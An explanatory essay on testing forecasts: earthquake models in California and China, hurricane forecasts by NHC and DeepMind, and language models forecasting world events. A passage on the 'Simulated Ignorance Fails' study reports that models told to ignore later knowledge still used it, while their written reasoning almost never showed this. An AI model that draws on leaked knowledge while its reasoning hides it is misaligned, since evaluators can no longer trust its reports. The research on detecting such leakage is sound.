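| January 2013 – July 2016 | 131 | 81 | ETAS combined with a kernel model | 4.16 |
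| October 2016 – August 2018 | 38 | 33 | ETAS with a changing background rate | 1.91 |

(The counts for STEPJAVA are for the smaller region it covers.)

The gains were largest in the periods with major aftershock sequences, because HKJ's forecasts do not change in response to them. In the short period dominated by the 2012 Brawley swarm in southern California, even the best model's lead over HKJ was not significant. The significance test treats the days as independent, so it may overstate the significance of the other leads.

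Comparisons between similar models are more useful to developers. Two of the ETAS versions differ only in how widely they smooth earthquake locations, and the one with less smoothing was significantly better from 2013 to 2016. Models whose fitting data included smaller earthquakes also did slightly better than those fitted only to larger ones. These gains are encouraging for the detailed catalogues that machine learning now produces, but Bayona and colleagues call the gains statistically insignificant in the supplement to the preprint.

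The choice of score affected the rankings here too. Bayona and colleagues found the oldest ETAS version slightly better than STEP during the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence. Serafini and colleagues scored the same two models with a different measure and found STEP consistently better in the weeks after the earthquake.

The comparisons for magnitude 4.95 and above had seven and six earthquakes, too few to detect gains as small as those reported for neural networks over ETAS.

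Official forecasts in other countries have also had mixed results, as Bayona and colleagues recount. In New Zealand, ETAS matched the number of earthquakes in the six months after the 2010 Darfield earthquake, but forecast too many in the three months after the 2016 Kaikōura earthquake. Italy's system has generally agreed well with observations, but not during the sequences of 2012 and 2016–2017. A test that covers only one or two major sequences can therefore easily give the wrong impression of a model.

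### No neural network took part

None of the models in the database is a neural network. Bayona and colleagues mention neural point processes only as models to test in the future, so the California result is not evidence for or against them.

Two kernel models came closest to machine learning. They smooth past earthquakes in space, time and magnitude, and estimate patterns from the data instead of assuming Omori's law or the Gutenberg–Richter law. Both passed the location test, and combinations of them with ETAS were the most informative forecasts from 2013 to 2016. This result gives some prospective support to the hybrid approach that Stockman and colleagues recommend for neural networks.

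Developers can now run a neural network on the days covered by the stored forecasts and compare the results. The test would be pseudo-prospective for the network, though the old models made their forecasts before the earthquakes happened. To avoid leakage, Serafini and colleagues tell developers to train only on earthquakes before 2008. A comparison that includes the first forecasts should use an earlier cut-off, the end of July 2007.

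### What the wait costs

The main results came out 19 years after the first forecast and eight years after the last. By then, many of the models were out of date. Two of the ETAS versions had parameters fitted to earthquakes from 1898 to 1984, and CSEP's rules did not allow updates. Freezing a model makes the test fair, but the results may apply to a version its developers replaced long ago.

Frozen programs can also contain errors. One model for earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above forecast a long-term rate about 4,600 times the rate its developers had published. Bayona and colleagues recommend a review of its code. The program passed the initial checks and ran for more than five years, which suggests that reproducing the developers' results is not enough.

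Software and computer problems can also disrupt a test. CSEP retired STEP in January 2013 because of a software licensing problem, and system failures permanently destroyed some forecasts, especially after 2016. Most of the models are missing forecasts for some days, but none for more than 23. A few missing days do little harm unless they fall just after a large earthquake. Four models also had two different forecasts for the same day, and the team kept the newer one if neither looked more plausible. This affected only five days, but it shows that even an automated test can involve small choices.

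The models also joined and left at different times, so the comparison has six periods. Each period has fewer earthquakes than the full test, and a model's total gain depends partly on which sequences occurred while it was running.

The required format is also outdated. Each forecast gives only an expected number of earthquakes per bin, so researchers had to assume a distribution afterwards, and either two or 20 models passed depending on which one they assumed. CSEP's newer software also accepts simulated catalogues, which contain the full range of outcomes. Another program, floatCSEP, lets researchers publish an experiment's rules, data and models as code that others can run, so a test no longer depends on a single computing centre.

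### Replaying the past in order

A pseudo-prospective test avoids the wait for new events. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that combines ETAS with California's long-term fault forecast. It compared forecasts for each day from August 2008 to August 2018, each based on 100,000 simulations, with 17,655 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more.

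The number of earthquakes was generally consistent with the forecasts, including during the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence, but swarms were harder to forecast. UCERF3-ETAS had a positive information gain over the older CSEP models in most periods, but during swarms its gain over models with a data-driven component was around zero or negative.

This comparison favours UCERF3-ETAS because it came out in 2017, after most of the test earthquakes, whereas the CSEP models had to forecast them before they happened. The gain may still be real, since UCERF3-ETAS uses fault information that the other models lack. But the hybrids that failed to beat HKJ are a reason to wait for a prospective result.

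The longest such test outside California is in China. Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, used AoyuX, an online platform for testing forecasts in the Sichuan–Yunnan region. For each month from January 2000 to December 2023, they refitted two versions of ETAS to the earlier earthquakes and simulated the month 100,000 times. One version had the same background rate everywhere, and the other let the rate vary by location.

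The version with a varying background did better where data were plentiful, such as when the test counted all earthquakes above magnitude 3.0 or 3.5. This supports the suspicion that the EarthquakeNPP benchmark underestimates ETAS by giving it a uniform background. With higher magnitude thresholds and smaller map cells, chance variation hid any difference, even after 24 years.

Li and colleagues also had to deal with months in which a cell had more earthquakes than in any of the 100,000 simulations. Counting simulations would give that outcome a probability of zero and therefore an infinite penalty. They compared extending the distribution with a power law, assigning a fixed minimum probability, and leaving the case out. The choice could change which version ranked first. They prefer the power law, which has support from the theory of ETAS, but they knew the outcomes when they chose it. Leaving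 the cases out is the worst option for rare events because it removes the months that matter most.

AoyuX has also issued real forecasts for the region since June 2024, for periods from a month to a year. Both models in the published test are versions of ETAS, and AI components are only planned, so AoyuX has not yet provided a prospective comparison with machine learning either.

### Hurricanes give an answer within months

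Weather models make new forecasts every day, and one hurricane season is enough for a first comparison. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and maximum wind up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm from all the available data. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues published the official results for 2025 in *Forecast Verification Report* in March 2026, four months after the season ended.

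Their rules prevent several of the problems described above. All the models in a comparison must have forecast the same cases. A model run that finishes too late for NHC's deadline doesn't count. Instead, the comparison uses the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position, because that is what a forecaster would have had. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline:

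$$\text{skill}=100\,\frac{e_b-e_f}{e_b}$$

Here $e_f$ is the forecast's average error and $e_b$ is the baseline's. For tracks, the baseline uses only the storm's recent motion and the behaviour of past storms. NHC's two-day track forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 had an average error of about 99 km and a skill of 72%, which implies a baseline error of roughly 350 km.

The table compares NHC's forecasts with the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble.

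| Region, 2025 | NHC forecasts issued | Track | Maximum wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 240 | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | NHC better at 12 and 96 hours, about equal otherwise |
| Eastern North Pacific | 298 | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours | NHC among the best at all lead times |

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind had lower track errors than NHC across the Atlantic and Pacific combined. The official report shows that DeepMind's advantage came at different lead times in the two regions and was small in the Atlantic.

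There were far fewer storms than forecasts. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, so each averaged about 18 forecasts, and forecasts six hours apart tend to share the same error. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. A slight lead across 11 storms could be luck. The longer-range lead in the Pacific is better evidence, because NHC set accuracy records there that year.

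NHC's forecasts are also not an independent baseline. According to the National Weather Service, forecasters began using AI models as guidance during the 2025 season. If they followed DeepMind's model when it was right, the official forecast would improve and the model's measured lead would shrink. The comparison therefore shows whether forecasters should rely on the model more, but it doesn't measure how much the model has already helped them.

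DeepMind's lead has been larger so far in the 2026 season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, by 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than NHC's, with the largest difference at five days. The two were about equal on maximum wind, where a weighted combination of models did best. These figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, and are not an official verification. The five-day result is also based on fewer storms than the shorter-range results, because a five-day forecast counts only if the storm still exists five days later.

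*NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) gives the final count for 2026 as 10 named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which became a hurricane, and 20 in the eastern Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) attributes the contrast to a very strong El Niño. The 2026 results will therefore come mostly from Pacific storms in an unusual year. Even so, DeepMind's model has now done well in two quite different seasons, which is stronger evidence than a large lead in one.

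Users need more from a forecast than a small average error. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts had the smallest errors but jumped back and forth between runs, while NHC's moved steadily towards the right track. Local 10 explains that NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials may have to order an evacuation based on one forecast. But the evidence that DeepMind's model is less consistent comes from a single storm, and NHC's official comparison of consistency does not include the model.

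A model that forecasts one quantity well may forecast another poorly. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model also had lower track errors than NHC, but it had no skill at forecasting maximum wind. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the wind error to about a third of its previous size in a retrospective test on the 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single forecast, not to the ensemble that forecasters prefer. It can be tested on new storms in the coming seasons.

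ECMWF has also opened real-time testing to outside teams through its AI Weather Quest, which began in 2025. Teams submit forecasts every week for conditions about three to four weeks ahead. As with CSEP, nobody can tune a submitted forecast to the outcome, but here the outcome is known within weeks. A year still provides only about 52 rounds, and neighbouring weeks are not independent, so small differences between the leading teams will take several years to confirm.

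## Language models that forecast world events

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also give probabilities for elections, wars and company results. Expert human forecasters clearly beat them in live tests in 2024 and 2025, although several studies in 2024 suggested that the models already rivalled human forecasters. In live tests in 2026, the best AI systems were about level with top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

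Much of the published evidence still comes from tests on past events. Leakage is especially hard to prevent in these tests because the model may have read about the outcome.

### From question to probability

A question about world events needs exact rules for deciding the answer. One example from the forecasting website Metaculus is whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March 2026. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the forecast as

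$$\hat\pi=\hat P(Z=1\mid I_t)$$

$Z$ is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes, and $I_t$ is the information available before time $t$, when the forecast is due. Leakage is any information the model uses from outside $I_t$.

Metaculus runs 65 simple bots to compare language models. They handle a yes-or-no question in four steps:

1. A program gives the language model the question, some background and the rules for deciding the answer.
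2. A news search service adds summaries of recent articles, and the program states the date.
3. The model writes down how much time is left, what the answer would be if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. Its instructions say that the world changes slowly most of the time.
4. The model ends with a probability.

The leading systems are more elaborate. One, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's simple bots finished in the top ten of its tournament.

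### How the answer gets into a backtest

Live forecasts can take months to check, so researchers often use a backtest, in which the model answers questions with known outcomes as if it were an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the answer can reach the model through its training, its search results or the choice of questions.

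Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, and researchers often assume that the model contains no later information. The date is only a guide for users, and training on user feedback can add newer information. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and, when asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, responded that it had no information about one. When Paleka and colleagues changed the cutoff in the prompt to November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October. It is safest to use only questions that resolved after the model's release, since its weights can't contain later information.

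Search engines can limit results to pages from before a certain date, but the dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues found a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can leak information through their ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

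Some developers filter out articles that obviously contain later information, but this can also make a model look better than it is. For example, an article might predict the wrong outcome, and its publisher might later add the right one. The filter would then remove the article, even though the original could have misled a real forecaster. It would be safer to search a copy of the web stored at the time of the forecast, using a search method that has learned nothing from later events.

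The choice of questions can also give away the answers, because a backtest needs questions whose answers are already known. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer can only be no. Conversely, if researchers in 2026 collect old questions of the form "Will this happen before 2036?", most of those already resolved will have the answer yes. Paleka and colleagues found that early resolution gave away the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and at least 10% in another.

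Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the question's existence is a clue that the answer is yes. On the benchmark it came from, even weak classifiers used such clues to get more than 80% of yes-or-no questions right. Researchers can avoid the early-resolution problem by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test.

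### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The newest models have the fewest test questions whose outcomes they haven't seen, so it would help if a model could ignore part of its knowledge on request. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), using nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and 276 had resolved after every cutoff. The models answered with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023.

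If the instruction worked perfectly and the two sets were equally hard, the models would do equally well on both. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier score. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars. Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference.

Models trained specifically to reason had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 versus 0.064), although almost 99% of their written reasoning did not mention later events. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether it has used the answer.

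The 52% that remained probably overstates the leakage. A model that followed the instruction would forecast the older questions at most about 15 months ahead, but the newer ones more than two years ahead, so it should do worse on the newer ones even without leakage. It is better to compare two models on the same questions. On questions that resolved in late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, had a worse score of 0.204. The two were about equally good on questions that could not have been in either model's training data. DeepSeek's training data may have included the outcomes or only the news leading up to them, but the model was supposed to ignore both.

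### Whether leakage can be measured

Another common check compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff. A sudden loss of skill after the cutoff can suggest that the model had memorised the earlier answers, but skill also falls as a model's knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score.

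Scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. If a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.12 to 1. Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to narrow this down. The first looks for a jump in error at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised answers stop there. The second uses a similar model with an earlier cutoff as a control. For example, the tested model's Brier score might worsen from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.18 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.15 to 0.19 on the same questions. The control's increase of 0.04 reflects the fading of legitimate knowledge, so the remaining 0.04 of the tested model's increase is leakage. Adding that to its original 0.10 gives an adjusted score of 0.14. This works only if both models' legitimate knowledge fades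 at the same rate.

They also show that a weak memory of the answer is enough to distort a score. If leakage moves an honest forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the true outcome, the Brier score improves by

$$b_0\,w(2-w)$$

where $b_0$ is the honest score. For an event that happened, an honest forecast of 30% scores 0.49. Moving it halfway to the truth gives 65% and a score of 0.12, which is 75% of the improvement from knowing the answer.

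Leakage matters when a lead is narrow. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a backtest in which AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for expert humans. The developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. If each forecast used 20 results and the leaks were independent, 28% of forecasts would include at least one leak. By the formula above, moving the forecast halfway to the truth on about 4% of typical questions would produce the whole lead.

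Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on pairs of models, with one model in each pair deliberately trained on leaked answers. The methods detected the leakage and found none in the clean models. Among leading models, they found one case of leakage concentrated at the cutoff. They found no significant leakage there in five models that the simple before-and-after check would have flagged. Those five may still have leakage on older questions, because news about an event keeps appearing for months and a model may remember older answers much better than those just before its cutoff.

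In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) instead look for leakage in the model's written reasoning. A program splits the reasoning into single claims, identifies when each became public, and weights each by how much it changes the forecast. The leakage rate is the share of the total weight that belongs to claims that became public after the forecast date. The table gives this rate for three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs.

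| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Instruction and date-limited search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Search, with leaked claims removed (TimeSPEC) | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

On another 827 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff, leakage rates with date-limited search were still 17–19%. The models' training data did not include those outcomes, so nearly all of the leakage must have come from the search results.

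The correction, called TimeSPEC, checks each claim's date, searches again if it finds leaks, and passes only verified claims to the final step. Search had improved Qwen's Brier score by 0.049, and removing the leaked claims reduced that gain by 0.015, so roughly a third of the apparent benefit may have come from leakage. But TimeSPEC can only remove leaks that the model writes down. The final step still uses a model that may have memorized the outcome, and Li and colleagues found that such memorization affects forecasts even when the written reasoning shows no sign of it.

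### Live tests against expert forecasters

The best evidence that AI systems forecast well comes from Metaculus's tournaments, where humans and bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. The human team has ten professional forecasters, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. The score is based on the difference between the teams' log scores, multiplied by 100. On a yes-or-no question, a team that leads by 20 points gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability that the other team did.

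| Season | Human lead, points per question | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The figures come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026). The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a bot lead of 2.4 points to a human lead of 4.9. The summer gap is smaller but less precisely estimated. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could be up to about 6 points better. A human lead as large as that of mid-2025 is still very unlikely.

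The best individual humans still did better than the best individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. Bots have also done well in Metaculus's open tournament, the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026, while the summer round was still running, a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

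ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity. The overall accuracy of Cassi AI's system did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41).

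The 39 superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. Of their questions, 57 market questions and 521 data questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. After this adjustment, Cassi's system led the superforecasters by 0.0047 on market questions in August 2026, but the two uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

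Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is not updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. Human skill has probably changed little in two years, so the more serious problem is that the humans and the AI systems never answered the same questions. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

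### Copying the market

A system can get a good score by copying other people's forecasts. In a backtest, old market prices may be in its training data. ForecastBench gives every participant, including the superforecasters, the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. When the institute that runs ForecastBench tested its own models, they scored 51.5 without that price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% gives 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' changes to the price lowered their score.

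Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The test uses the price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the entrants "were shown". The price in the prompt is ten days older and less accurate, so it is easier to beat, but about three-quarters of the leaderboard entries still fail to do so.

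Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the newer price, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, but the institute singled out Cassi because it had done best on the same leaderboard, so selection still biases Cassi's p-value downward.

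This objection applies less to the Metaculus result because the bots can't access the professionals' forecasts, though they may find market prices for similar questions.

### What a good tournament score leaves open

A proper score rewards honest forecasts on average, but when many questions depend on one event, a prize for first place can reward a bold guess. Suppose 20 questions all depend on an election that either side is equally likely to win. A forecaster who answers 50% to each gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who picks a winner and answers 90% or 10% accordingly gets 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler tops the leaderboard half the time. Correlation also makes the tests less precise. If the 99 spring questions came in groups of three, with a correlation of 0.3 between score differences in the same group, they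 would provide only as much information as about 62 independent questions.

The questions also have short horizons. Those in the spring tournament opened and resolved within about five months, so the result provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2035. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled.

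Very small probabilities are the hardest to check. If 99 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance that none happens is 91%. A tenfold difference in risk therefore makes a tournament with no events only about two and a half times as likely. The Brier score hardly helps, because it barely penalises such small absolute errors. A system could match superforecasters in every tournament so far and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the risk of a nuclear war.

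*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and AI did solve one. A single miss is weak evidence, but Alexander also points to a long list of other forecasts that underestimated AI progress. If nearly all the errors are in the same direction, the forecasters may well be biased, but a list of failures can't show how often they were right.

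### Checks that need no outcome

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known, because a model's probabilities must be consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a government will fall this year and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will survive. Someone who bet at those odds would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the government falls and 50 cents for one worth €1 if it survives. They would lose 10 cents either way, because the tickets cost €1.10 together and only one of them pays out.

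Correcting the inconsistency improves the score whatever happens. Lowering both forecasts by five points, to 55% and 45%, reduces the total Brier score from 0.41 to 0.405 if the government falls and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it survives.

Researchers can build many such checks from the rules of probability:

- An event can't be more likely by June than by December.
- Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.
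- Rewording a question without changing its meaning shouldn't change the answer.
- A forecast should equal the weighted average of the forecasts under each condition. If an election is a toss-up, and a recession has a 40% chance under one winner and 20% under the other, the overall chance must be 30%.

The last check is useful because people who choose between policies need conditional forecasts, which tournaments rarely test. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems to be significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

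Consistency checks can also expose errors in long-range forecasts and small probabilities before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a war a 1% chance in each of the next ten years, assuming no war before then, it should give a 9.6% chance of war over the whole decade. If it gives 3%, at least one of its answers is wrong. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, or whether either is close to the true probability.

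A model can also pass every consistency check and still forecast badly, because probabilities can agree with one another and be inaccurate. Developers can add a program that adjusts the answers until they agree, but this may do little for accuracy. The checks do not reliably detect leakage either, because a model that has memorised every outcome is perfectly consistent when it gives 100% to what happened and 0% to everything else.
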